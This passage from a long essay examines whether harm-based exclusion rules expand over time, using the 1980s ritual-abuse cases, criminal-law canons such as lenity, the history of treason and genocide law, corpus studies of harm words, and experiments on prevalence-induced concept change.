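The ritual-abuse prosecutions of the 1980s went wrong in a different way. Staff at the McMartin preschool in California were accused of molesting children in satanic ceremonies and killing animals in front of them. Interviewers had pressed the children with leading questions. The case lasted from 1983 to 1990 and produced no convictions, although one defendant spent about five years in jail. Courts elsewhere convicted people in similar cases but later overturned many of the verdicts. A survey led by the psychologist Gail Goodman and published in 1994 covered more than 12,000 accusations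 of ritual abuse and found no substantiated case of an organised satanic ring.

Investigators had widened what they accepted as a sign of abuse, not the concept itself, since anyone would call such ceremonies abusive. Some of them counted a child's denial as evidence that something had happened. Before Kempe's discovery, doctors in the 1950s had refused to believe that parents were injuring children, and some investigators in the 1980s, determined not to repeat that failure, believed too readily. Kempe's X-rays were evidence that didn't depend on what anyone believed about the parents, whereas the satanic cases rested mainly on testimony that the questioning itself had shaped.

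A few examples on each side can't show that widening is *mostly* learning. That would require something like a complete list of widenings and an agreed way to judge each one. The examples do suggest checking whether an observer could detect the damage without first accepting the new label, as one could with Kempe's fractures and Wood's lost job. This is much harder to check for distress that consists only of disapproving of what other people believe, or for the idea that speech can injure people psychologically.

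### Do mild cases make severe ones seem less serious?

Even a correct widening might have a drawback if people come to take a category less seriously once it contains milder cases. Cikara doubted this would happen. She wrote that people happily call cerulean "blue" and are no less likely to call navy "blue" as a result.

*Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) tested the worry in five studies with 1,819 American participants. Two studies were about workplace bullying, two about trauma and one about sexual harassment. Some participants learned about a harm through marginal examples, others through severe and typical ones, and others through a mixture. In all five studies, participants who saw marginal examples thought the harm was less serious than participants who saw severe ones did.

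The result for mixtures is more relevant to concept creep, because a concept that has expanded still includes its severe cases. Dakin and colleagues predicted that adding marginal examples to severe ones would disproportionately reduce perceived seriousness. The studies did not consistently support this prediction. People may simply form an impression of the average case, which becomes milder as mild cases are added.

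Cikara's analogy holds in a limited form. Someone may agree that navy is blue and still, after seeing a lot of cerulean, think of blue as a fairly pale colour. Similarly, people who learn that the sample rule covers shunning might still agree that it covers torture, but feel less urgency about enforcing it. Judgments made minutes after reading a few examples are weak evidence about what would happen over decades.

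### Who pays for a wrong inclusion

Most of the benefits that Cikara and the other commentators describe come from protective uses of a concept, such as treatment, insurance and support. If a clinic gives counselling to someone who doesn't need it, the clinic loses some money and the patient loses a few afternoons. When an exclusion rule is applied by mistake, by contrast, the people it names are the ones harmed.

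In their commentary, Cascardi and Brown welcomed broad diagnoses as a way for people to get treatment. But Cascardi and others had earlier warned, in work cited in Haslam's article, that broad definitions of bullying in state laws could oblige schools to report and investigate playground teasing.

A rough calculation shows how much the difference matters. Let *p* be the probability that a borderline case really does involve severe suffering. Covering the case is worthwhile if the expected cost of leaving it out, *p* × (cost of a wrong omission), exceeds the expected cost of covering it, (1 − *p*) × (cost of a wrong inclusion). This means covering it whenever *p* is greater than

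cost of a wrong inclusion ÷ (cost of a wrong inclusion + cost of a wrong omission).

Suppose the borderline case is shunning, and that failing to act on it causes a loss of 9 units if the suffering is severe. The table applies the formula to three possible responses, using invented losses.

| Response to shunning | Cost if the suffering is not severe | Act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Free help for people who have been shunned | 1 | 0.10 |
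| A fine on the community | 9 | 0.50 |
| Permanent loss of the community's share | 81 | 0.90 |

Someone who puts *p* at 0.6 should offer help and impose the fine, but not take the share. Without changing their concept of suffering, they can consistently read "severe" broadly in a law that funds support and narrowly in a law that excludes.

This doesn't mean exclusion rules should always be narrow. If captives are being tortured and a wrong omission means a loss of 810 units, taking the share is justified whenever *p* is above about 0.09. Captives need protection at least as much as anyone Cikara had in mind. But a government might be able to rescue them and ban the practice while leaving the torturers' other resources alone, and exclusion would then add little protection in return for the extra loss.

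Mistaken exclusions may also last longer. Psychiatrists changed their minds about homosexuality partly because gay activists disrupted their meetings from 1970, and because John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist, addressed their 1972 convention in a mask to protect his career. A community that had lost its share, and perhaps its vote, would find it much harder to make itself heard. Fricker explains that harms go unnoticed because the people who suffer them have no part in shaping shared concepts, and this would then apply to the people the rule had wrongly excluded.

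## The view that wording and institutions decide

The ratchet depends on the odds at each review, and people who hold the third view think that the drafters of a real rule largely set those odds. A rule that any majority of officials can reinterpret will probably develop differently from one with a closed list of wrongs, an independent court and a duty to resolve doubts in favour of the accused. The fact that a rule mentions harm would then be very weak evidence of whether it will grow.

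Criminal lawyers have the most experience with this problem. They have developed interpretive canons, which are standing rules for how judges should read a text, and several of these exist to keep terms in criminal laws from expanding in meaning.

### What the canons would do to the sample rule

The most basic canon is that there is no crime without a law. Article 22 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, states this principle (full text in the University of Nottingham's *Nullum crimen sine lege*). Conduct must have been a crime when it took place. Judges must read definitions of crimes strictly, may not extend them by analogy, and must resolve any ambiguity in favour of the person under investigation or on trial. Corsi (2019), in *An Argument for Strict Legality in International Criminal Law*, divides the principle into four requirements: a law must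 exist, predate the conduct, be certain, and be read strictly by judges. She argues that international judges have used a looser version and should adopt the strict one.

Article 22 would forbid a court to take away a community's share on the ground that shunning is like solitary confinement. The court would instead have to hold that shunning is itself the infliction of severe suffering, which is harder to defend. But a determined court could describe almost any analogy as an interpretation.

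The rule of lenity tells judges to read an ambiguous penal law in favour of the accused. A classic example is *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). McBoyle had received three years in prison for transporting a stolen airplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, under a law that covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An airplane fits those words, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law did not apply to aircraft. Justice Holmes reasoned that a law should give fair warning in language that ordinary people understand, and that people who hear "vehicle" in such a list think of something that moves on land.

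The word "being" can cover a hen, much as "self-propelled vehicle" can cover an airplane. If the drafters of the sample rule and their contemporaries had only persons in mind, a court that followed *McBoyle* would probably let animal farmers keep their share. People who fear concept creep would welcome this result. But it would be terrible for the hens if their suffering is as bad as some people think, because the rule of lenity resolves doubt in favor of the accused and never in favor of the possible victim.

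Judges also interpret a general word by the words around it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fishing captain had ordered his crew to throw undersized grouper overboard so that officials could not use the fish as evidence. Prosecutors charged him under a law that set a maximum sentence of 20 years for destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. Four justices concluded that "tangible object", listed after "record" and "document", meant something used to record or preserve information, such as a hard drive. A fifth agreed that the law did not cover fish. Justice Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, argued that it did, because a tangible object is ["an object that's tangible"](U.S. Supreme Court).

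The Court applied the same reasoning in *Fischer v. United States* (2024), which arose from the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. One clause of a statute punished tampering with records and documents, and the next punished anyone who "otherwise obstructs" an official proceeding. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Fischer v. United States* (2024) explains that the Court limited the second clause to people who impair records, objects or other things used in the proceeding. Eliason (2024), in *Fischer v. United States*, objected that the justices had ignored the text, since a mob that forces Congress to flee has plainly obstructed its proceeding. The votes crossed the usual political lines, with Justice Jackson, a liberal, joining the majority and Justice Barrett, a conservative, dissenting.

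In the sample rule, the only nearby words that narrow the meaning of "suffering" are "inflicting" and "severe". They give some protection to a demeaning creed, because a person who feels degraded by what others believe has not obviously had anything inflicted on her. A list of examples would narrow the meaning further. If the rule said "torture, mutilation, enslavement or other severe suffering", shunning would look out of place beside the other items, although a harsh beating might not.

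Finally, courts can strike down a penal law that is too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a law that required at least 15 years in prison for certain armed offenders with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. One clause counted as a violent felony any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary way of committing each crime and then estimate how risky that was. After trying to make sense of the clause in four earlier cases, the Court struck it down. But it said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that require judging how risky a defendant's actual conduct was.

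The word "severe" might therefore be workable, since courts often judge how bad an actual injury was. "Requires" is harder to apply. To decide what realizing a value system requires, a tribunal must imagine a future in which the system's adherents get their way, and two tribunals could imagine very different futures.

A drafter who took all this seriously might write something like:

> No share goes to a value system whose adherents torture, mutilate or enslave persons, or inflict similar suffering on them, without their consent. Judges shall not extend this rule by analogy and shall resolve doubts in favour of the accused. Nobody shall lose a share for any other harm.

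Under this version, torturers still lose their share. Animal farmers and followers of demeaning creeds keep theirs, and communities that shun very probably do too. Parents who beat their children harshly would have to argue over whether the word "similar" covers them. The drawback is that people who openly plan to torture captives keep their galaxy until they begin the torture.

These canons apply to penal laws, and a tribunal might say that it was allocating resources, not punishing anyone. The drafters would therefore be wise to write the canons into the rule, as the Rome Statute's drafters did.

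### Punishment by analogy

Some legal systems have instead told judges to go beyond a law's wording. In the 1890s Germany's highest court refused to treat tapping electricity as theft, because electricity was not a "thing", and the legislature had to create a new offence in 1900. In June 1935 the Nazi government changed the criminal code so that judges could punish an act that no law covered if it deserved punishment according to the basic idea of some penal law and "sound popular feeling". Judges were to apply whichever law fitted best. The Allies abolished the provision after the war.

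The Soviet Russian criminal codes of 1922 and 1926 had a similar clause. If a code did not cover a "socially dangerous" act, the court could apply the article on the most similar crime. Soviet legislators dropped this power in 1958.

Under clauses like these, judges could extend the sample rule to a disliked creed without changing the meaning of its words, because they would need only a resemblance and a popular feeling. But Denmark's criminal code has also allowed punishment for acts entirely comparable to those a statute covers, and Danish courts have not used this to persecute unpopular groups. Nazi judges hardly needed the analogy clause. In 1936 they interpreted the ban on "sexual intercourse" between Jews and other Germans to include other sexual acts. The comparison suggests that who the judges are and whom they answer to can matter more than the code's rule of interpretation.

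### Treason

Treason is perhaps the best test of the third view, because drafters in two countries tried to keep its definition from expanding and had very different results.

In fourteenth-century England, judges sometimes treated vague wrongs such as usurping royal power as treason. Landowners had a financial reason to object, because a traitor's land went to the king, while an ordinary felon's land went to his lord. In 1351 Parliament passed a statute that listed the treasons. The main ones were "compassing or imagining" the death of the king, his wife or his heir, waging war against the king in his realm, and helping his enemies. The list also included counterfeiting the king's coins and killing certain high officials. In new kinds of cases, judges were to wait for the king and Parliament to decide whether the act was treason.

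A statute of 1534, under Henry VIII, made it treason to call the king a heretic or a tyrant. In 1547, soon after Henry died, Parliament repealed the treasons added during his reign, and in 1553 it returned to the 1351 list, though it created new treasons under later monarchs.

Judges also stretched the original words, despite the instruction to wait. They decided that anyone who planned to depose or imprison the king was imagining his death, because a deposed king was likely to die. In 1683 a court convicted the politician Algernon Sidney partly because of an unpublished manuscript defending resistance to kings. Judges extended "waging war" to riots with a general political aim, and applied it to apprentices who pulled down brothels in 1668. In 1794 the government tried Thomas Hardy, a shoemaker who campaigned for wider voting rights, on the theory that his campaign would end in the king's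 overthrow, but the jury acquitted him.

This history is strong evidence for the view that narrow rules grow. The statute had a closed list and even a clause against judicial extension, and neither was enough. Before 1701, however, English kings could dismiss judges who displeased them. (Tenure wasn't a complete cure, since judges again treated rioters as traitors in 1710.)

The framers of the US Constitution knew this history. They wrote that treason "shall consist only in" waging war against the United States or adhering to its enemies, giving them aid and comfort. They left out the offense of imagining the ruler's death, which English judges had stretched furthest. For a conviction, they also required a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same overt act. Because the definition is in the Constitution, Congress can't widen it by ordinary legislation.

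Early American courts still borrowed from English judges. In the 1790s they convicted men of waging war because they had used force to resist federal taxes, and Presidents Washington and Adams pardoned those sentenced to death. In 1807 Chief Justice Marshall held that plotting a war is not waging one, and a jury acquitted the former vice president Aaron Burr later that year. The Supreme Court reversed a treason conviction in 1945 because the witnesses had only seen the defendant meeting German saboteurs in public places, which did not prove he had helped them.

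Federal prosecutors have brought only a few dozen treason cases to trial since 1789. Since the trials that followed the Second World War, they have charged one person, Adam Gadahn, who made propaganda for al-Qaeda and died before anyone could try him. Treason therefore stayed a narrow category through a civil war, two world wars and the Cold War, when many officials would have liked to use it. The wording alone can't explain why it stayed narrow, because the English list of treasons was also closed. The American version added a demanding standard of proof, a text that legislators could not easily change and, eventually, judges who took both seriously.

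### Genocide in law and in ordinary speech

The word "genocide" is much younger. Sands recounts in *Can a Country Be Guilty of Genocide?* that the Polish jurist Raphael Lemkin coined it in 1944, and that the United Nations adopted a convention against it in 1948. According to the definition in Prospect's *Genocide, in all the circumstances*, a perpetrator must intend to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, and commit one of five kinds of act, such as killing members of the group or preventing births within it. The drafters left out political groups and most of what Lemkin had called cultural genocide.

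Legislators have not changed that definition since, and the Rome Statute repeats it, but ordinary use has broadened. Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, for example, concluded in 2015 that the schools that separated Indigenous children from their families and languages had been part of a "cultural genocide". Some lawyers want the legal concept to broaden too. Zsuzsanna Deen-Racsmány, in Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”* (2026), cites a growing number of scholars who think that the convention already covers an intent to destroy a group socially or culturally. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, had rejected this reading.

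The ICJ has also made genocide hard to prove. The evidence must be fully conclusive, and when judges infer intent from conduct, genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference. *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, May 2026) describes these standards as designed to make findings of genocide "institutionally rare".

On 19 November 2026, the ICJ found for the first time that a state had committed genocide. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the judges voted nine to six that Myanmar's forces had killed and injured Rohingya people, and had tried to prevent births among them, with the intent to destroy a substantial part of the group. Myanmar said it had been fighting insurgents. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) reports that the majority kept both standards but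 applied them to the evidence as a whole, including earlier discrimination, hate speech, and attacks on children. The majority added that a state can have a military aim and a genocidal one at the same time. The dissenters thought the majority had weakened the threshold by adding up so much background evidence.

Marko Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), concluded that the Court had loosened its definition of genocidal intent only a little and had kept the strict test. But he found its assessment of evidence substantially more flexible than before, and saw some validity in the dissenters' complaint. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, similarly thinks the judges agreed that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. Cohen and Shany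 (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, are more critical and warn that the new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

A definition can therefore stay fixed for 78 years while courts become more willing to find that a case meets it. Something similar happened in the ritual-abuse cases, although in Myanmar the dispute was about the purpose of the killings, not whether they had happened. A tribunal applying the sample rule would face the same difficulty with "requires", since it would have to infer what a value system demands from what its adherents say and do. Even so, the first state to lose such a case was one whose forces, the court found, had killed thousands of civilians, not one that merely held views the convention's drafters disliked.

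### A crime that shrank

Blasphemy was once a harm-based crime in England. In 1676 the judge Matthew Hale, who also wrote the defence of marital rape discussed earlier, upheld the prosecution of John Taylor for calling religion a cheat. Hale argued that such words dissolve the obligations that hold civil society together.

By 1883 a judge could tell a jury that people may attack even the fundamentals of Christianity if they do so decently. This raised the threshold for blasphemy from denying the religion to insulting it. The last person imprisoned for blasphemy in England was John William Gott, in 1921, but a jury convicted the newspaper *Gay News* of it in 1977. When Muslims tried to prosecute Salman Rushdie over *The Satanic Verses*, a court refused in 1990 to extend the offence beyond Christianity. Parliament abolished the offence in 2008.

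Judges and legislators limited the crime of blasphemy to more severe cases and declined to extend it to new kinds of cases. Most people had stopped believing that mockery of religion would make society fall apart.

### Why growth is easier to remember

People who argue that exclusion rules expand over time usually cite only the ones that did. They often mention laws against terrorism and extremism because the expansion of those laws made news. Rules that keep the same meaning don't make news. Bigamy, for example, still means marrying a second person while married to the first.

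This selection bias can be large. Suppose that out of 100 narrow rules, 10 grow, 80 stay about the same and 10 shrink, and that writers discuss half of those that grow, 2 percent of the stable ones and 10 percent of those that shrink. They would discuss 5 rules that grew, 1.6 that stayed the same and 1 that shrank. About two thirds of the well-known examples would be rules that grew, even though only a tenth of all the rules did.

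The same complaint applies to defenders of the third view, who choose the examples of treason and genocide for their stability. A fairer test would be to take every harm-based rule that a legislature passed in a given decade, including the unremarkable ones, and track them all for fifty years. Researchers would also have to decide how to count a rule that officials stopped enforcing.

### Amendments, weak canons and other charges

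One objection to the third view is that legislators can amend whatever judges read narrowly, as Congress did after *McBoyle* when it added aircraft to the stolen-vehicle law in 1945. A defender can reply that this is how the canon should work, because elected legislators made the change in public, 14 years later, and it applied only to future thefts. If the drafters of the sample rule fear even open amendments, they can entrench the text, as the American framers did with treason. But entrenchment would block good widenings as well as bad ones. It would protect unpopular creeds and also prevent a later generation from adding animals or digital minds.

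A more damaging objection is that judges don't take lenity very seriously. Many American courts turn to it only after every other method has failed, and the justices in *Yates* mentioned it as a last resort after they had decided what the words meant. Anita Krishnakumar examined several years of Supreme Court decisions about statutes in *Reconsidering Substantive Canons* (2017) and found that the justices seldom invoked policy-based canons, which include lenity, and that these canons rarely decided the outcome. In international law, too, Schabas writes in *Strict Construction and the Rome Statute* that Article 22(2) "has been rarely cited and even more rarely applied".

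Such findings don't fully measure the effect of lenity, because when a prosecutor drops a doubtful charge, there is no judgment to count. But they suggest that drafters should rely mainly on definitions, lists and standards of proof, and treat lenity as a backup.

Officials who can't use a closed category may also turn to another one. Instead of treason, American prosecutors have used laws against espionage and sedition, and the narrow definition of treason didn't protect the people they charged. The socialist leader Eugene Debs received a ten-year sentence for a 1918 speech against the First World War, and the government executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953 for conspiracy to commit espionage.

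Sometimes the substitute is milder or has its own safeguards. For the sample rule, the important question is which categories can be used to take away a group's share. If a neighbouring rule against "destabilising" values carries the same penalty, enforcers can use that rule and leave the meaning of "severe suffering" unchanged. The tighter draft is meant to prevent this by ruling out any other harm as a ground for exclusion, but it would work only if the courts enforced that sentence against the officials who appoint and pay them.

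## Have harm concepts widened?

The three views lead to different predictions about how words for harm have changed. If a general pressure makes harm-based rules grow, most harm words should widen steadily to cover both milder cases and new kinds of cases. If widening is mostly moral learning, it should come in bursts as people discover particular harms, and some words might narrow, as "mental disorder" did when psychiatrists removed homosexuality from it. People who hold the third view have no firm expectation about everyday usage, but they expect that written definitions can stay the same while it changes.

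### How researchers measure widening in text

Researchers test these predictions on corpora, large collections of dated text. The simplest measure is frequency, a word's share of all the words in a given year. A rise in frequency shows that people discuss a harm more, but not that they count more things as instances of it.

Semantic breadth is the variety of contexts in which a word appears. A program turns each sentence containing the word into a list of numbers, or vector, so that sentences on similar topics get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Breadth is 1 minus the average similarity of all pairs of vectors.

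For example, suppose one number records how much a sentence concerns school and another how much it concerns work. Three sentences about bullying from 1985 have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The cosines of the three pairs are 1, 0.71 and 0.71, which average 0.80, so the breadth is 0.20. Three sentences from 2015 have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their cosines are 0, 0.71 and 0.71, which average 0.47, so the breadth has risen to 0.53. Real vectors contain many more numbers, and researchers compare dozens of sentences from each period.

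This measure mainly captures horizontal creep. If people started to call a single playground shove "bullying", the new sentences would still be about school, and breadth would hardly change. For vertical creep, researchers use a severity index, which is the average score of the words within five words of the target. The scores come from a survey in which 1,827 Americans rated almost 14,000 words from 1 to 9 for how unpleasant they were and again for how agitated they made the reader feel. Adding the two ratings gives each word a score from 2 to 18.

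Researchers assume that if a word comes to cover milder cases, the words near it will become milder too. In psychology abstracts, the words near "anxiety" have an average severity score of 7.9, while "disorder" scores 10.1. If "disorder" replaced 10 average-scoring words out of every 100 near "anxiety", the average would rise to (90 × 7.9 + 10 × 10.1) ÷ 100 = 8.12.

### Which words spread to new contexts

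*Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) used the Google Books database to measure the frequency of moral words in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. Its list of harm words included words for both cruelty and care. These words became slightly less common until about 1960, apart from rises around the two world wars, and much more common from about 1980. Their frequency showed no linear trend over the whole period (the correlation with year was −0.06), so looking only at the years since 1980 gives a misleading picture of the century.

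Haslam and colleagues later wrote that harm was the only one of five moral domains to show this steep rise from around 1980. But Wheeler and colleagues reported that the use of words about purity, and of general moral words such as "good" and "evil", also rebounded sharply at about that time. Some of the growth in harm language may therefore reflect a broader return of moral language.

Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019), in *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, compared the breadth of harm-related concepts across four decades, from the 1980s to the 2010s, using 871,340 abstracts from psychology journals. "Addiction", "bullying" and "harassment" had broadened since the 1990s, but "prejudice" had narrowed somewhat. The use of "addiction" had shifted from narcotics toward gaming and smartphones. "Trauma" had become much more common without becoming much broader,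 although its closest associations had shifted from physical injury toward psychological stress.

All five words changed most between the 1980s and the 1990s, and progressively less after that. This looks more like a burst than a steady drift, though four decades is a short period to judge from.

In *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, Vylomova and Haslam (2021) used psychology texts from 1970 to 2017 and concluded that most of the concepts they studied had become "broader and milder". *Semantic Shifts in Mental Health-Related Concepts* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2023) lists "trauma" and "prejudice" among the words that earlier research had shown to broaden. Whether those two words have broadened seems to depend on the method and the texts used.

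In *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024), Baes, Haslam and Vylomova then tried to measure breadth together with sentiment (how pleasant the words around a term are) and intensity (how emotionally arousing those words are, or how often people add words like "severe"). In texts from 1970 to 2016, they found that "mental health" and "mental illness" both broadened in psychology abstracts, but "mental health" narrowed in general American English.

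They also tracked a neutral word, "perception", for comparison, and it broadened in both corpora. Some of the apparent creep in harm words may therefore come from changes that affect many words, such as journals covering a wider range of topics. Time usually explained more of the change in the two mental health terms than in "perception", so harm words might still be broadening faster than others, but a single neutral word is not enough to establish the normal rate.

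### Do the words now cover milder cases?

*The semantic inflation of “trauma” in psychology*, by Baes, Vylomova and colleagues, was the first test of vertical creep, and it supported the prediction. It found that the words around "trauma" became less severe across 825,628 psychology abstracts published between 1970 and 2017.

Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*, found that the language around those two words became more severe from 1970 to 2018, although they had expected the same decline. Severity rose both in psychology abstracts and in a general American corpus of more than 500 million words. The rise was steadiest for "anxiety" in psychology, where the year accounted for 73 percent of the variation in the severity index.

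Writers had increasingly surrounded "anxiety" and "depression" with clinical terms such as "disorder". They had also begun to mention the two together, and since each word has a high severity score, each raises the other's index. Xiao and colleagues accepted that people might be using this clinical language for everyday distress. If so, the threshold for calling something "depression" could have dropped while the index rose. This is a serious problem for the measure, because vertical creep could raise or lower it.

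Baes and colleagues tried to address this problem in their 2023 study of six other words. They counted how often 17 medical terms, such as "symptom" and "treatment", appeared near these words, and then estimated the change in severity with that count held constant. In psychology abstracts, severity around "stress" rose without this adjustment but fell with it. Severity around "distress" did not decline significantly in either corpus, with or without the adjustment.

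Haslam co-wrote every study described so far. In *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, Pisl, Bucur and Podina (2025) ran an independent test on the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles from 1970 to 2023. The language around "depression" became more severe, but there was no clear trend for "anxiety" or "trauma". The trend for "depression" was no longer significant once they accounted for how closely each text resembled writing about mental health. Journalists had probably come to use the word more for an illness and less for other things, such as an economic slump, so the rise doesn't show that people now think of depression as worse.

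The table summarises the results for individual words. A dash means that these studies give no separate result.

| Word | Variety of contexts | Severity of neighbouring words |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Widened in psychology | Fell in psychology and general American English |
| Bullying, harassment | Widened in psychology | – |
| Prejudice | Narrowed somewhat in the 2019 analysis, but widened according to a later summary | – |
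| Trauma | Stable in the 2019 analysis, but widened according to a later summary | Fell in psychology, no clear trend in the *New York Times* |
| Anxiety | – | Rose in psychology and general American English, no clear trend in the *New York Times* |
| Depression | – | Rose in all three |
| Stress | – | Fell in general American English, rose in psychology before the adjustment and fell after it |
| Grief | – | Fell in general American English, no clear trend in psychology or the *New York Times* |
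| Worry | – | Fell in general American English, rose in the *New York Times*, fell in psychology only after the adjustment |
| Anger | – | Fell in psychology only |
| Distress | – | No clear trend |

Because the results for "worry" conflicted, Pisl and colleagues warned that differences between corpora may be larger than the trends researchers are trying to detect. They also found that a falling average can mislead. Severity declined across the names of specific mental disorders as a group, but when they analysed 19 of these names separately, severity was stable for 18 and rose for one. The average may have fallen because newer, milder diagnoses joined the group while the older names kept their meanings.

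There is moderate evidence that several harm words have spread to new kinds of cases, but much weaker evidence that they now cover less severe ones. People who expect the sample rule to expand from torture to harsh beatings are assuming the second kind of change.

### What might cause the widening

*Harm inflation* (Haslam, Dakin and colleagues, 2020) reviews the research and discusses possible causes, including a growing sensitivity to harm, which Haslam had originally considered the main cause and linked to a liberal moral agenda. The timing fits, since harm words became more common from about 1980 and the largest changes in the five words' meanings in psychology came soon afterward. But word frequency is an indirect sign of sensitivity, and broader meanings could themselves make the words more common, since people have more occasions to use "trauma" once it covers more experiences. The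 explanation could also become circular if researchers treat broader concepts as evidence of sensitivity and then use sensitivity to explain the broader concepts.

Another possible cause is that serious harm has become less common, so people attend to milder cases. Some laboratory experiments support this mechanism, but its role in history is largely untested. If it were the main cause, the words that widened most should be those for the harms that declined most. Researchers could check this by comparing each word's breadth with a record of how common the harm was, but these corpus studies don't do so. Anxiety and depression may not fit this explanation, because some research suggests that they have become more common.

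People also redefine words deliberately. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls people "opprobrium entrepreneurs" if they try to extend a term of condemnation to conduct it did not previously cover. Individual examples are easy to find. The activists who chose the term "sexual harassment", for instance, wanted to change how people judged such conduct. But motives can't be inferred from word counts, so there is little evidence about how much of the overall trend is deliberate. Haslam and colleagues point out that people on the left tend to favour broad concepts of prejudice and abuse, but that much of the criticism of expanding psychiatric diagnoses also comes from the left, often from people who blame drug companies.

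Deliberate redefinition might matter more to an exclusion rule than to the general widening of harm concepts, because a single well-organised campaign could get the rule's wording changed.

### From words to written rules

These studies have a selection problem similar to that of famous examples of expanding laws, because researchers mostly chose words they already suspected of creeping. None of the target words appears in the sample rule. The texts are in English and come mainly from psychologists, journalists and other professional writers, who may not use words as judges or ordinary people do. Vylomova and colleagues called for tests in other languages and disciplines, and for research on whether words unrelated to harm also broaden.

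Data on word use can't show whether written rules have widened too. The legal definition of genocide, for example, has stayed the same while people have come to use the word more broadly in conversation. Psychiatry may offer the closest systematic evidence on written rules, because its diagnostic manual sets out criteria for each disorder. Haslam and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of studies in which the same people were assessed under successive editions of the manual, from 1980 to 2013. It found no general tendency for later criteria to cover more people. The exceptions were attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, autism, and some eating and substance use disorders, whose criteria had expanded.

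This result favours the third view, but the manual's editors did add new disorders, much as legislators might leave "severe suffering" unchanged and add a second ground for exclusion. Comparing editions also can't show whether clinicians now apply an unchanged criterion more loosely.

The best evidence would come from rules whose text stayed the same for several decades. Researchers could collect case files from each decade, remove the dates and ask people to rate the severity of each act without knowing the court's decision. The raters would judge by today's standards, but they would apply them to cases from every decade.

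The files would have to include cases the court rejected. Suppose a court always convicts when severity exceeds 70 on a 100-point scale. Early prosecutors bring only cases spread evenly between 85 and 100, so the average conviction scores 92.5. Later prosecutors bring cases spread evenly between 50 and 100, and the average drops to 85. Someone who looked only at convictions would think the court had lowered its threshold, but the acquittals would show that it had stayed at 70.

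Researchers could repeat the exercise in several languages and for neutral legal categories such as "vehicle". If the threshold fell in most harm-based rules but not in neutral ones, that would be strong evidence that harm-based rules tend to grow. If it fell only under certain courts or kinds of wording, that would support the third view. To test the moral learning view, a separate group of raters could read only about what happened to the victims, with every legal label removed. They would then judge whether victims in the newly covered cases had suffered as much as victims in the older ones.

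## Do people widen a category when its clear cases become rare?

Collections of text can show that a word's meaning has widened, but rarely why. In a laboratory, researchers can make clear instances of a category rare, keep everything else the same, and see whether people start to include borderline cases. Psychologists call such widening prevalence-induced concept change.

If officials also widen a category when its clear cases become rare, this might supply the asymmetry that the ratchet argument depends on. An exclusion rule that worked would make torture rare, which might then lead officials to see severe suffering in milder cases.

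### Dots, faces and research proposals

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) reported seven experiments in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In the first, 21 students each looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the others, the blue share was 50 percent for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6 percent and stayed there. By the end, the students for whom blue became rare were calling some in-between dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while those who saw the steady mix still judged the same shades as they had at the beginning.

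The shift was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become less common, and when the share of blue dots fell suddenly instead of gradually. In another experiment, with 91 students, the researchers asked some to give the same answer whenever they saw the same dot again. They promised some of these students that the five most consistent would win $10. The instruction alone didn't reduce the shift, but the estimated shift was about 30 percent smaller in the group that could also win money than in the group with no instruction.

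In the fifth experiment, the trend was reversed: as blue dots rose from 6 to 50 percent, 22 students became less willing to call in-between dots blue. So this mechanism can narrow a category as well as widen it. If torture became more common, officials might grow more tolerant of harsh beatings. The mechanism leads towards a broader rule only while severe harm is declining, though a successful exclusion rule would tend to cause that decline.

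Levari and colleagues found the same pattern beyond colours, when 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. They found it again in a final experiment that resembles the work of a tribunal, in which 84 students played members of an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 proposals for scientific studies. Other people had already rated how acceptable each proposal was. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant, describe it as a natural remedy for itching, and record their reaction when it made them itch. For some students, clearly unethical proposals made up a third of the first 96 and then fell to about 4 percent. These students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals at the end than at the beginning, while students who saw a steady mix did not.

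The seven experiments had small samples, totaling 342 people, all Harvard students. Each student made hundreds of judgments, so the researchers could measure changes within a person fairly well, but students pressing keys in a laboratory may not behave like judges. The students had no record of their earlier decisions, no colleagues to disagree with them and no lawyer arguing the other side, and nobody lost anything when they rejected a proposal.

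### How a mild case can come to look severe

One explanation is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe it as a combination of two comparisons. A person considers where a case lies between the mildest and the most extreme cases they have seen, and also how many of those cases are milder. In symbols,

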